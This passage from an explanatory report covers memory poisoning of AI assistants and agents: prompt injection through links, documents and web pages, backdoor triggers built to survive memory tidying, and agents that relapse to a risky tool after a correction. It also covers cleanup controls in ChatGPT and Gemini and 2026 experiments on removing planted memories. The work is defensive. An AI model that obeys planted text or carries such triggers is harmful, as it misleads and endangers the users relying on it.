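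MITRE also grades techniques by the evidence that someone has used them. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. MITRE grades memory poisoning "Demonstrated". The catalogue does include real crimes against users of AI tools. In 2025, someone published a fake tool for sending email through the Postmark service, waited until it was popular, and then released a version that secretly sent the publisher copies of users' messages.

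MITRE's July catalogue came out five months after Microsoft's report, which cites MITRE's entry for memory poisoning. MITRE doesn't explain why the companies' links didn't change the grade. It may not consider a marketing department a hostile actor, or it may want evidence that an assistant saved something.

One source, the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, claims that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before OpenAI's fix in December 2025. It is another AI-generated entry, and the OECD warns readers not to take such entries as its official view. Radware describes only its own demonstrations and mentions no theft from anyone. It told OpenAI in September 2025 that an improved version of the attack had worked every time in tests. Radware's account is the better evidence, and the OECD entry probably misreports a demonstration as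 a real theft.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none, because a user who buys a product on a biased recommendation may never notice anything to report. The AI vendors are best placed to find victims, but none appears to have published the results of a search for them.

### What an administrator can find

Microsoft supplies ready-made searches for organisations that use its security products. One checks employees' email, and another checks messages in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, for links to AI assistants with a pre-filled message containing a word such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative" or "cite". A third shows who clicked such a link, if the organisation uses Safe Links, a Microsoft service that checks links in messages. The searches cover a week by default, and an administrator can extend them to 30 days.

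A match shows that an employee received or clicked a suspicious link. The administrator then has to ask that employee to check the assistant's memory list, because the search doesn't cover it. The word list is also crude. It includes "future", so the search would flag a harmless link to a summary of an article on the future of farming but miss a request to "bear this company in mind". The searches also can't find memories planted by a document, an image or a comment on a web page, which don't need a special link. An entry planted in January is still in the account in June, when the record of the click is outside the 30-day window.

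A private user has no such logs, but she can search her browser history for the same words, a method Microsoft also mentions, or reread her old chats. The table compares what each party can see. The vendor's column is partly inferred from how these services work.

| Trace of the attack | Administrator with Microsoft's searches | Private user | Vendor of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in a message | Can search the whole organisation for up to 30 days | Can look through her own messages | Usually can't see it |
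| Click on the link | Visible with Safe Links | Perhaps in her browser history | Probably in its web logs |
| Text that caused the entry | Visible if it was in a link | In the chat, or in a document she may not have read closely | In the chat data, while the vendor keeps it |
| Saved entry | Not visible | In her memory list | In its database |
| Same entry in many accounts | Not visible | Not visible | Can search for it |

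The last row matters most. A user who finds an entry calling some website a trusted source can't tell whether it came from something she said. Only the vendor can see whether the same sentence about the same website appears in 40,000 accounts, which would make it fairly obvious that someone planted it.

### Web shells on Exchange servers

With other kinds of software, too, attackers have kept their access after a fix. Public records show who did the cleanup in two of these cases.

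In January and February 2021, hackers broke into organisations through unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, email software that organisations run on their own computers. They left behind web shells, small scripts that let an outsider control the server. Microsoft made the flaws public on 2 March and released updates. Installing them did not lock out hackers who already had access, so *Remediating Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, told organisations to update and also to act on any signs of a break-in.

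Owners removed web shells from thousands of computers, according to the Justice Department (2021), but hundreds remained at the end of March. On 13 April, with a court's permission, the FBI removed those that one early hacking group had left. It sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell. The FBI did not update the servers or look for other malware. The department calls the servers "vulnerable", so some owners had probably not updated them either.

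Like a web shell, a planted memory stays in place after the vendor closes the route it came in by. Many server owners failed to finish removing web shells, even with detection tools, public warnings and six weeks to do it. TechRadar reported that Microsoft's one-click tool helped even small businesses without security staff close the flaws, but finding and removing the web shells was harder. ChatGPT users in 2024 had less help with planted memories than these server owners had with web shells.

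The FBI could recognise its target more easily, however. Each web shell had a unique file name, which made it hard for an owner to find, but the FBI (2021) could identify them all by the folder they shared, and no owner could have wanted one. Memory entries have no such marker, and the same sentence about running shoes could be a real preference for one user and a planted memory for another.

The other difference is that the FBI needed a court order to access the servers, because they belonged to the victims. Planted memories are already in the vendor's database, so the vendor can reach them without entering anyone else's system. It still has to comply with privacy law and its own terms.

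### Login sessions after the Citrix Bleed patch

In the second case, attackers stole access rather than leaving something behind. Many organisations use Citrix NetScaler devices to let staff log in remotely. After a login, the device gives the user's browser a session cookie, which proves that the user has already logged in. From August 2023 or earlier, attackers used a flaw later named Citrix Bleed to read these cookies from the device's working memory. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory with the FBI and other agencies, explains that a stolen cookie let attackers in without a password or a second login step. Criminals linked to the LockBit ransomware group used the flaw to enter Boeing's parts and distribution business.

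Citrix released a patch on 10 October. It stopped attackers from stealing more cookies, but the ones they had already stolen still worked. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security company Mandiant had found organisations still being hacked after installing the patch. Mandiant told administrators to end all sessions on each device after updating it. HC3's *Citrix Bleed Vulnerability* (2023), an alert from the US health department, listed five commands for doing so.

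Something similar happens when a vendor blocks the planting of new memories but leaves existing entries active. In both cases the fix protects people the attacker hasn't reached yet, but those already attacked need a second step, and someone has to tell them about it.

The second step was easy for Citrix administrators because they could end every session without working out which ones were stolen, and staff only had to log in again. The equivalent for ChatGPT is to clear the whole memory list, which also deletes the entries the user wanted.

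Citrix also warned its customers that compromised sessions would survive the patch. An assistant's vendor could give a similar warning without looking at anyone's data. For example, when OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, it could have added a line to the release notes advising users to check their memory lists if they had opened strangers' documents in ChatGPT.

### Should vendors search stored memories?

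A general warning helps only the users who read it and can recognise the planted entry. A vendor could do more by searching accounts for such entries and notifying the affected users.

The vendor has better information about planted memories than its users do. When a researcher reports an attack, the vendor receives the hostile text and usually learns what the resulting entry looks like. It can then search every account for that entry, and may be able to match each result with the message or document that came just before it. ChatGPT's data exports show that OpenAI keeps much of this information. The vendor also knows when it blocked the route the attack used to write memories, so it knows which months to search.

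Acting early would also help with deleted memories. OpenAI may keep logs of them for up to 30 days, so it might be able to restore what an attack had erased if it looked within that time. OpenAI took about three months to fix SpAIware, and by then logs of anything deleted in the first weeks would probably have been gone.

Privacy is a serious objection. Memory lists contain diagnoses, family troubles and political opinions, and people who accept that ChatGPT uses these to answer them may not accept a security team reading them. An automatic search for one known sentence is much less intrusive, since no employee has to read the other entries. Having a model assess every entry is more intrusive, and having employees review the doubtful ones is more intrusive still.

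The broader search would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a vendor has 100 million accounts with 32 entries each, the rough average from Dash and colleagues' data. That makes 3.2 billion entries. If one in 100,000 is planted, there are 32,000 planted entries. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one ordinary entry in 1,000 would find 28,800 planted entries and flag about 3.2 million ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be right. Apart from the average, the assumptions are invented, but any detector that relies on judgement will have this problem as long as planted entries are rare. A search for the exact wording of a known attack would produce far fewer false alarms, but it would miss any entry that the attacker or the model had worded differently.

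If the vendor deletes the entries it finds, it may delete something the user wanted her assistant to remember. An entry asking for short answers without warnings might be her own choice. Entries planted by the companies' links are harder to judge, because some readers may be glad to have a favourite website treated as a trusted source. A vendor that removed such entries would be deciding which businesses its assistant may favour, and some of those businesses may be its competitors.

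The FBI's operation faced a similar objection. Verdict reported that the FBI had cleaned the servers without their owners' knowledge or permission. The FBI then tried to notify all the owners, either directly from an official address or through their internet providers. An assistant's vendor can ask before deleting a memory. It could stop loading a suspicious entry, show it to the user along with the document or link that produced it, and let her decide whether to keep it. Scammers would find a notice on the memory page harder to imitate than an email.

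These objections are strong against automatic deletion based on a model's judgement, but much weaker against an exact search for memories planted by a reported attack, followed by a notice to the user. The vendor learns little it didn't already know from such a search, and a mistake wastes a few seconds of the user's time.

### What vendors are known to do

Microsoft lists four kinds of protection in Copilot and its Azure AI services. It filters prompts for known attack patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, lets users see and control saved memories, and monitors for new attacks. Only the memory controls deal with existing entries, and users have to do that work themselves. Microsoft's report doesn't mention searching memories already stored in customers' accounts.

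OpenAI and Google have not publicly described such a search either. Embrace The Red wrote in 2024 that hostile changes to ChatGPT's memory remained until the user removed them by hand. A vendor could have deleted known attack entries later without announcing it, perhaps to avoid alarming users or helping attackers.

Researchers could check this from outside by leaving the planted entry in a test account when they report an attack, then looking again after the fix. If the entry had disappeared, the vendor had probably removed it. If it was still there, the vendor might have spared the account because it recognised it as a researcher's, so a second account that the vendor didn't know about would be a better test. No one appears to have published such a test.

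## From a list of entries to a rewritten summary: deletion in today's ChatGPT and Gemini

Searching an account for a planted memory is simplest when memory is a list. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now draw on all of a user's past conversations besides the list, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, European subscribers got the feature on 8 May, off by default. Free users began to get a lighter version, based on recent conversations, on 3 June.

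A user could now delete every entry on her list, and ChatGPT might still know what some of them had said.

### What ChatGPT took from past chats

OpenAI did not publish the details of the feature, so Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print the hidden text it loads at the start of a chat, and compared the results on two accounts. Embrace The Red reported in May 2025 that the saved memories were still there, and that outside text could still add to them. Below the saved memories, the hidden text had several blocks that ChatGPT had compiled from earlier chats: notes on how the user liked answers, summaries of old subjects, and facts such as his name, city and profession. The user could not see these blocks in the settings or edit them.

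One note on Rehberger's main account recorded that in early 2024 he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to remember keywords and facts, "often fictional". A trace of his memory tests therefore remained outside the list more than a year later, correctly described as tests. An ordinary victim's chats would contain no hint that a false fact was false, so a note based on them might repeat it as true.

Another block covered about 40 recent chats. It held the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which Rehberger suspected was partly a precaution against prompt injection. Text in a stranger's document could not enter this block directly, although he found a very limited way to influence the few words that summarised each chat. Text from the companies' "Summarize with AI" links would have entered more easily, because it arrives as the user's own message.

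Printing the hidden text was not a reliable way to inspect it. In one overview, ChatGPT listed "3 memory-wipe events" that were not in the saved memories. Rehberger thinks the model inferred them from recent chats about memory. OpenAI still suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, which may reveal a planted detail but can't confirm that all of them are gone.

### Restoring an earlier list

In 2024, users could delete memories but had no control for restoring them. On 15 October 2025, OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro users view and restore earlier versions of their saved memories on the web.

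Suppose the physiotherapist from the earlier example had opened her hostile document in March 2026:

| Date | What happens | Entries on her list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Nothing unusual | 7 ordinary entries, including her nut allergy |
| 2 March | The document makes ChatGPT add four entries and delete the allergy | 6 ordinary, 4 planted |
| 20 March | ChatGPT has since saved three more details from her chats | 9 ordinary, 4 planted |
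| 21 March | She restores the version of 1 March | 7 ordinary, including the allergy |

She gets the allergy detail back and removes all four planted entries without having to recognise any of them, even the plausible one about running shoes. She also loses the three details saved since the attack, but she can copy them out beforehand and add them again.

She needs to know roughly when the attack happened, because the version of 3 March would contain the planted entries and lack the allergy. An old version can also bring back something she has since deleted on purpose, including an entry from an earlier attack. Restoring the list also leaves the chat and the document in her account, and ChatGPT may have learned the same false preference from them.

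The October update also let users search their saved memories and sort them by date, which makes it easier to spot a batch of entries that arrived together. ChatGPT also began moving less important memories into the background, based partly on how recent they were and how often the user talked about the subject. This is less helpful for cleanup, because a planted entry about running shoes could stay in the background all winter and become prominent again when the user starts training in spring. Users can also lower an entry's priority themselves, but that doesn't delete it.

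### The memory summary

On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began replacing the list of saved memories with a memory summary for Plus and Pro users in the United States, and planned to extend it to other countries and free accounts over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) explains that a background process reads many of the user's chats and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers about her. OpenAI had used an early version of this process alongside the list since April 2025, but had not considered it good enough to use alone.

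OpenAI's main complaint about the list was that entries went out of date. A note that someone is going to Singapore in July is wrong by August, and the new system is meant to change it to say that they went. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's own test results, in which accuracy over time rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the new one, and recall of facts from 67.9% to 82.8%.

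Continual rewriting could remove some planted memories without any help from the user. If a planted entry gives the user's year of birth as 1922 but her chats mention her fortieth birthday, a process designed to reduce contradictions may drop the entry. A planted preference for a certain brand of shoe wouldn't create such a contradiction, so it may instead be merged into a sentence about her running, her job and her trip to Porto. She would then have no separate entry to delete.

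Rewriting also makes it harder for a vendor to search accounts for a reported attack, because the background process may have reworded the planted preference. Users get less warning, too, because ChatGPT can revise the summary when they aren't chatting, and there is then no reply in which to show a "Memory updated" notice.

### What each control deletes

A remembered detail can now be stored in several places. On its current help page, OpenAI tells users who want to remove a detail to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the Library (ChatGPT's store of uploaded and generated files), and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT also uses custom instructions, which users write themselves. The available controls vary by plan and region.

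| Control | What it removes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | Nothing; ChatGPT should bring the subject up less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Correcting the summary | The wrong statement in the summary | The original statement in its source |
| Deleting a saved memory | That entry | Mentions of it in past chats; OpenAI may also keep a log of it for up to 30 days |
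| Deleting a chat | The conversation | Any separate saved memory created from it |
| Switching off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT learned from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may form new memories if the user turns memory on again |
| Disconnecting an app | ChatGPT's future access to the app | Past chats that already used the app's content |

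"Don't mention this again" is the control most likely to mislead someone cleaning up after an attack. It suits a user who is tired of hearing about an old hobby, but if the memory was planted, it may only stop the chatbot from mentioning it and leave every copy in place.

The summary is also incomplete by design. OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or from sources it doesn't display individually. A planted preference can therefore affect answers without appearing in the summary. OpenAI promises only that "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the summary, so it is unclear whether it also deletes remembered details that the summary omits.

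The 30-day logs are a smaller worry because, according to OpenAI, a deleted memory no longer personalises answers. But if a planted memory collected private information, OpenAI may keep a copy for a month after the user deletes the memory.

### Following one planted sentence

The physiotherapist now has the memory summary and has connected Gmail. An organiser emails her a guide to a local race, with a hidden sentence in the guide claiming that she loves Tarnwick running shoes. She uploads the guide to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. No researcher demonstrated this exact sequence, but it follows from OpenAI's description of where memory comes from.

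The original guide stays in Gmail, and ChatGPT keeps the uploaded copy in her Library. If the injection works, the chat now contains the false preference, and ChatGPT may also store it as a saved memory. Later, the background process reads the chat and adds the preference to her memory summary. When she asks for advice on new shoes in October, ChatGPT recommends Tarnwick. She replies that they sound perfect, so a second chat now supports the false preference in her own words.

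If she deletes only the line in the summary, ChatGPT could learn the preference again from one of the other copies. OpenAI lists the places to clear but gives no full sequence. Its rules imply roughly this one:

1. Open the sources below the odd recommendation, find the chat where the preference began, and read it. It should show which file was responsible, and she will need that information after the chat is gone.
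2. Delete the saved memory, if there is one. Where the option exists, she can switch to the older "Saved memories" view in settings to look for it.
3. Delete the first chat and any later ones that repeat the preference, including archived chats.
4. Delete the guide from the Library.
5. Delete the email, or disconnect Gmail if she no longer wants ChatGPT to read it.
6. Correct the memory summary.
7. Look at the summary again some days later, because deletions and memory updates take time to spread.

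The order of the middle steps doesn't matter much, but the summary should come after them, because ChatGPT could otherwise rebuild the line from whatever remained. The October chat is the easiest copy to miss because nothing in it looks like an attack.

She could have avoided most of this work by opening the guide in a temporary chat. These chats don't create or update memories, and files uploaded to them don't go into the Library. Since 27 August 2026, OpenAI has let users save a temporary chat, but saving it turns it into a regular chat, which memory can use. If she saved the chat to keep the race summary, she would also make the attacker's sentence available to memory.

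### Memory files on a Mac

OpenAI added another store on 13 August 2026, when it launched Computer History for the ChatGPT app on the Mac. The feature logs clicks, keystrokes, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*. ChatGPT turns this activity into written summaries that it can use later. Computer History is off by default, and at launch it was open to Pro, Business and Enterprise users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A week later, OpenAI extended it to Pro users in those places.

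The app deletes the raw activity files from the Mac after 48 hours. The summaries are plain text files that remain until the user deletes them, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. The user can clear the last ten minutes, hour or day, or the whole history, and can open the file behind each timeline entry.

OpenAI warns that Computer History raises the risk of prompt injection, since ChatGPT might follow hostile instructions on a website the user visits. In the attacks of 2024 and 2025, the user had to give ChatGPT a document, ask it a question or click a link. With Computer History running, viewing a page in her browser might be enough. The warning doesn't mention planted memories, but a summary of what she read could plausibly carry an attacker's claim into later chats.

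Plain text makes cleanup easier because she can search the files for "Tarnwick" with any text editor and see exactly what they contain, which the memory summary doesn't allow. But the files are not encrypted, so other programs running under her account may be able to read them too. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes warned that the files could give data-stealing software a ready-made map of someone's working day.

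Deleting a file from the Mac may not be enough either. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* points out that when ChatGPT uses one of these summaries in a conversation, OpenAI stores that text on its servers under the same rules as other chats and memories. The user would then have to delete the file, the chat and anything ChatGPT remembered from the chat.

### Deleting from Gemini

Google still keeps a list of saved entries for Gemini. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying answers, updated in the summer of 2026, now call these entries "Instructions for Gemini" in most places and "Saved info" in some regions. They stay until the user deletes them. A separate Memory feature uses her past chats to produce what Google calls personalised insights. To stop Gemini from using information from a chat, she has to delete that chat.

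If the physiotherapist had given the race guide to Gemini, the false preference could be in the places below.

| Where it is | How to remove it | How long it stays otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Saved info | Delete the entry | Until she deletes it |
| Chat in Gemini Apps Activity, her Gemini history | Delete the chat | 18 months by default; she can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Email or file in a connected app | Delete it in that app | Until she deletes it there |
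| Chat that a human reviewer has read | She can't | Up to three years, separated from her account |

As with ChatGPT, she should read the chat before deleting it. She can then delete the saved entry, then the chat and any later chats that repeat the preference, and finally the email. Disconnecting Gmail would not remove what Gemini had already copied into her chats. Google warns that Gemini's answers may take days to reflect the email's deletion, so an odd answer the next morning doesn't prove that she missed a copy.

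Because chats and memory entries have different time limits, a user who waits can lose the conversation that showed where a false entry came from. Under the default setting, a chat from February 2025 would have disappeared in August 2026, while an entry planted in that chat would still be on the list.

The copies that reviewers have read are more a privacy problem than a memory problem. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so they should not affect how Gemini personalises her answers.

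Google's instructions for saved info don't describe a way to restore an earlier version of the list. If an attack had changed or removed an entry, she would have to find the original wording in an old chat or remember it.

Two newer Gemini features can add copies. Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out longer tasks, keeps notes and code on a remote computer, and these can include personal details from connected apps. According to Google, deleting Gemini activity does not affect these notes and code, and the user has to clear them in Spark's settings. Gemini can also import memories and chats from other AI services, which it saves with the rest of her activity. A user who left ChatGPT after an attack could therefore bring the planted memory with her. She would do better to clean the old account first or read the exported memories before importing them.

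### Better tracing without a complete list

ChatGPT's newer memory helps most when the user has already noticed something odd in an answer. Since 15 January 2026, Plus and Pro users have been able to open any past chat that ChatGPT used for an answer. A user puzzled by a shoe recommendation may now be able to trace it to the race guide in two clicks, and she can correct a false statement directly. In 2024, she would have had a list of entries with no links to their sources.

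She is worse off if she has seen no symptom and only suspects that a document was hostile. In early 2024 she could read the whole memory list and know that she had seen every saved memory, but she can't be sure of that with today's summary. The source labels don't solve this, because they appear only after a memory has affected an answer and, as OpenAI notes, may not show everything that shaped it. She is also unlikely to check the sources of a recommendation that seems sensible.

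Some users wanted the list back for other reasons. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that they had used saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" and found the change very disruptive. People who depend on the exact wording of their instructions need to see the stored text itself, as do people looking for an attacker's instructions.

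If her account allows it, she can come close to the old arrangement by switching back to saved memories and turning off "Reference chat history". ChatGPT would then rely mainly on entries that she can read, sort and delete one by one, and she might also be able to restore earlier versions. She would lose automatic updates and have to correct outdated entries herself. That seems a fair exchange for someone who regularly gives ChatGPT documents from strangers, though OpenAI now calls saved memories a legacy system and may not offer them much longer.

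## Experiments of 2026 on removing planted memories

OpenAI and Google explain what their memory controls delete, but neither appears to have published a test of whether a planted memory stays deleted. Seven studies from 2026 offer evidence from other software.

None of the seven experiments tested cleanup in ChatGPT or Gemini. Six ran AI agents with memory software whose contents the researchers could read, and the seventh tested a memory store with no assistant attached. Many of the agents ran on models from OpenAI or Google, but ChatGPT and Gemini also include software that controls what is saved, how it is reworded and when it is loaded. Neither company has published the full details of that software. The results therefore don't show how likely a cleanup is to work in either product, though they do show several ways in which one can fail.

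### Does a planted memory fade by itself?

Much memory software automatically merges related notes, replaces outdated ones and drops those that seem unimportant, so someone who finds a false entry might leave it alone and expect newer memories to displace it.

In *MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tidying removes a planted memory. They planted a backdoor, a memory that made the agent give bad advice only when a later question contained a certain made-up name. They then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation with one kind of tidying running, and measured how often the backdoor still worked and how often the agent answered ordinary questions correctly.

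| Kind of tidying | Backdoor worked after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds | Ordinary answers correct after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging notes | 96% | 92% | 93% | 81% |
| Replacing outdated notes | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Dropping unimportant notes | 95% | 90% | 94% | 86% |

When the software merged notes, it damaged the user's real memories more than the planted one. The backdoor weakened by only 4 percentage points, while ordinary accuracy fell by 12. The researchers blame the summarising step, which can blur related details or invent new ones.

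This planted memory was designed to last, however. Its trigger looked like a name because models tend to copy names unchanged when they reword a text. A connecting sentence tied the trigger to the bad advice, and without it the memory software often dropped the trigger or stored it separately from the advice. A planted memory without these features might fade faster.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted memories for longer. Its agents worked through series of up to 60 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. The attacker's text appeared once, in something the agent read during the first task. The researchers tested five open-source memory systems this way and counted the later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

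That share fell over time in four of the systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15%, even after more than 30 tasks, probably because Letta includes a core block of memory in the model's context in every session. In 2024, ChatGPT also added its list of memories to every new chat, so in this respect it was more like Letta than like the other four systems.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta loaded the planted text in only 8% of later tasks, and the agent never acted on it. They suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta put in its core block. Two other systems, A-MEM and Memora, also loaded the planted text much less often, as it had to compete with more entries. But when they did load it, the agent followed the planted text in roughly one task in eight, about as often as with a nearly empty memory.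 A question close to the planted text's subject could still cause it to be loaded.

### Is it enough to tell the assistant it is wrong?

Many users would respond to a strange answer by correcting it in the chat. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such corrections in *From Storage to Steering*, using agents built with two common developer toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each could choose between a safe and a risky version of a tool, and had a planted memory containing an instruction to prefer the risky one.

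After an agent chose the risky tool, the researchers corrected it in writing and gave it more tasks in the same session. The agent went back to the risky tool in 100% of trials, with every combination of model and toolkit. Agents with no planted memory, or with a harmless one, never chose that tool.

The correction failed because it left the stored entry in place. On the next task, the software loaded the entry again and gave it to the model as one of the user's standing preferences.

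The 100% figure may not carry over to other designs. By default, these agents had instructions to put stored preferences above their general guidelines. Removing that instruction had little effect on whether a planted memory initially worked, and the agents on LangChain still chose the risky tool in at least 94% of trials. But Xu and colleagues don't report a relapse test without the instruction. ChatGPT can also delete an entry when asked to forget something, which goes further than a correction that leaves the memory store unchanged. A user who corrects ChatGPT in a chat should still check her saved memories afterwards, because an apology doesn't show that they have changed.

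A correction from the developer worked better than one from the user, though not reliably. The researchers stored the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and told the model that the rules always took priority. They then repeated the original attack but not the relapse test.

| Toolkit and model | Chose the risky tool without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 8.3% |
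| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |

Claude followed the rule almost every time in one toolkit and less than half the time in the other. Even where the rule worked, it made the planted memory dormant but did not remove it.

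### Does deleting the entry stop the behaviour?

Deleting a planted memory should stop the false behaviour, because the behaviour depends on the stored text and the model itself learns nothing from the attack. Indirect evidence comes from *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which shares the name MemPoison with another paper. Gao, Xia and colleagues wrote 1,227 test cases, each with a correct answer and an answer that the attacker wanted, and ran them on ten models with three memory designs.

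The models gave the correct answer in 91% to 97% of cases when they had no planted memory, and the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of cases when they had one. Removing every planted record should therefore bring back the correct answer in most cases, although these runs did not test removal, since those without a planted memory had never contained one.

Gao and colleagues knew which records were planted, which users often don't know. Some of their attacks also used several entries that each look harmless alone. In one example, the first entry describes a company's two systems for running its software, the second describes the newer one as faster, and the third gives an address for it that belongs to the attacker. An agent that loads all three may send the company's software to the attacker.

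To find out which records matter, the researchers compared answers with and without them. Let r be the answer when the model sees every loaded record, and r₋ᵢ the answer when record i is missing. If d measures how much two answers differ, the influence of record i is

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ).

For two records, i and j, they also calculated

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ),

where r₋ᵢⱼ is the answer with both missing.

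Suppose d is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. If an attack needs both of two fragments, removing either one changes the answer, and so does removing both, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A user who finds and removes only one fragment stops the attack, although the other is still in her account.

The same formula shows why duplicates are harder to clean up. If two entries each contain the whole false claim, removing one doesn't change the answer, because the other still misleads the model. Only removing both changes it, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A user who deletes one entry and sees the same odd answer might wrongly conclude that the entry was harmless, or that deleting memories doesn't work.

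Stopping the false answer also doesn't guarantee a correct one. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 shopping, travel and customer support tasks that a GPT-4o agent had got wrong because of a faulty memory. They compared several repairs and counted one as successful only if the new answer contained every expected fact and none of the false ones.

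| Repair | Correct answer afterwards | Ordinary memories kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 41% | 0% |
| Delete the memories that the agent had loaded | 34% | 79% |
| Have a language model plan the repair | 77% | 100% |
| Delete the faulty memories and redo the steps that relied on them | 85% | 100% |

Clearing the memory removed the false fact but also facts that the agent needed for its answer. Deleting only the memories that the agent had loaded removed fewer of these needed facts, but sometimes missed a faulty memory. Neither repair corrected claims that the agent had made earlier in the conversation based on the false memory. A ChatGPT user who has deleted a planted memory would do better to ask her question again in a new chat, since the old one may still contain the false claim.

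The most successful repair method was the researchers' own. It used a log of which memories and tool results each of the agent's claims and actions rested on. The repair program followed these links forward from the faulty memory, kept any step that also had independent support, and had the agent redo only the remaining steps that affected the answer. The method required the faulty memories to be identified in advance. ChatGPT now shows users some of the sources behind an answer, but it doesn't give them a complete log like this one.

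### Can the good memories survive?

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted false rules in the memories of two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes. They then asked each agent to check its own security by comparing its memory with trusted files, and to delete or correct only what it could confirm was unsafe. They did not tell the agent which memory was false, or that there was one. They ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory software and model.

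A separate model, acting as judge, then compared the memory before and after the check and applied two tests to the final memory. To pass the removal test, the memory could no longer contain the planted rule as something to follow. To pass the preservation test, it still had to contain the substance of every ordinary memory on a list for that case. On average, 86.3% of the cases with a successfully planted memory passed the removal test, 62.5% passed the preservation test, and 56.1% passed both.

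| | Every required memory kept | At least one lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted rule removed** | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| **Planted rule still there** | 6.4% | 7.3% |

In the most common failure, the agent removed the attack but also lost something the user wanted. The user could easily miss the loss, because the odd behaviour would stop and the list would look clean.

In one case, a planted rule says that the agent may give a partner organisation the names and roles of adult volunteers without asking each of them again. The memories worth keeping include the usual practice of asking for confirmation and disclosing as little as possible. Both concern the same subject in much the same words, so an agent that deletes everything about sharing volunteers' names removes the safeguard along with the planted rule.

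Losing a single required memory failed the whole case in the preservation test, so a pass rate of 62.5% doesn't mean the agents lost more than a third of the good memories. In a hypothetical set of cases with ten required memories each, where every memory had an independent 95% chance of surviving, all ten would survive in only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰).

Results also varied widely around the average. With the same model (GPT-5.5) and the same core memory software (A-MEM), OpenClaw passed both tests in 93% of cases and Hermes in only 24%. The difference must therefore come mainly from the agent program and how it connected to the memory. Knowing only that a product runs on GPT-5.5 is not enough to predict its result, and this applies to ChatGPT too.

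The judge also made some mistakes. It agreed with each of two human reviewers on about 91% or 92% of a 500-record sample, so the rates could be off by several points. That error is too small to explain the gap between OpenClaw and Hermes.

In the study by Wang, Yu and colleagues, by contrast, the repair that targeted faulty memories deleted no ordinary ones, because the researchers had specified which were faulty. The two results suggest that finding a planted memory is harder than deleting it without losing ordinary ones, so a user who can trace an entry to a particular document has already done most of the difficult work.

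### Can copies bring a deleted memory back?

A planted memory can produce copies of itself when the assistant uses it. An agent loads the false instruction and acts on it. After the task, the memory software writes notes about the session, which can also contain the instruction. The physiotherapist created such a copy when she told ChatGPT that the Tarnwick shoes it had recommended sounded perfect.

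Yang and colleagues measured how often this happened in MemoryDojo. They classed an entry as an original if it came from the session in which the agent first read the attacker's text, and as a copy if it picked up the instruction later. The software left the memories it had loaded out of its session notes, so it could not create copies simply by saving those memories again. Copies still appeared in all five memory systems. The table covers the later tasks in which the software loaded any planted text.

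| Memory system | Loaded originals only | Loaded copies only | Loaded both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Graphiti | 63% | 18% | 20% |
| Letta | 46% | 1% | 53% |
| Mem0 | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Memora | 48% | 12% | 40% |

The researchers had tuned these attacks to each system. Copies turned up in 37% to 63% of such tasks with the tuned text, compared with 18% to 40% with untuned text.

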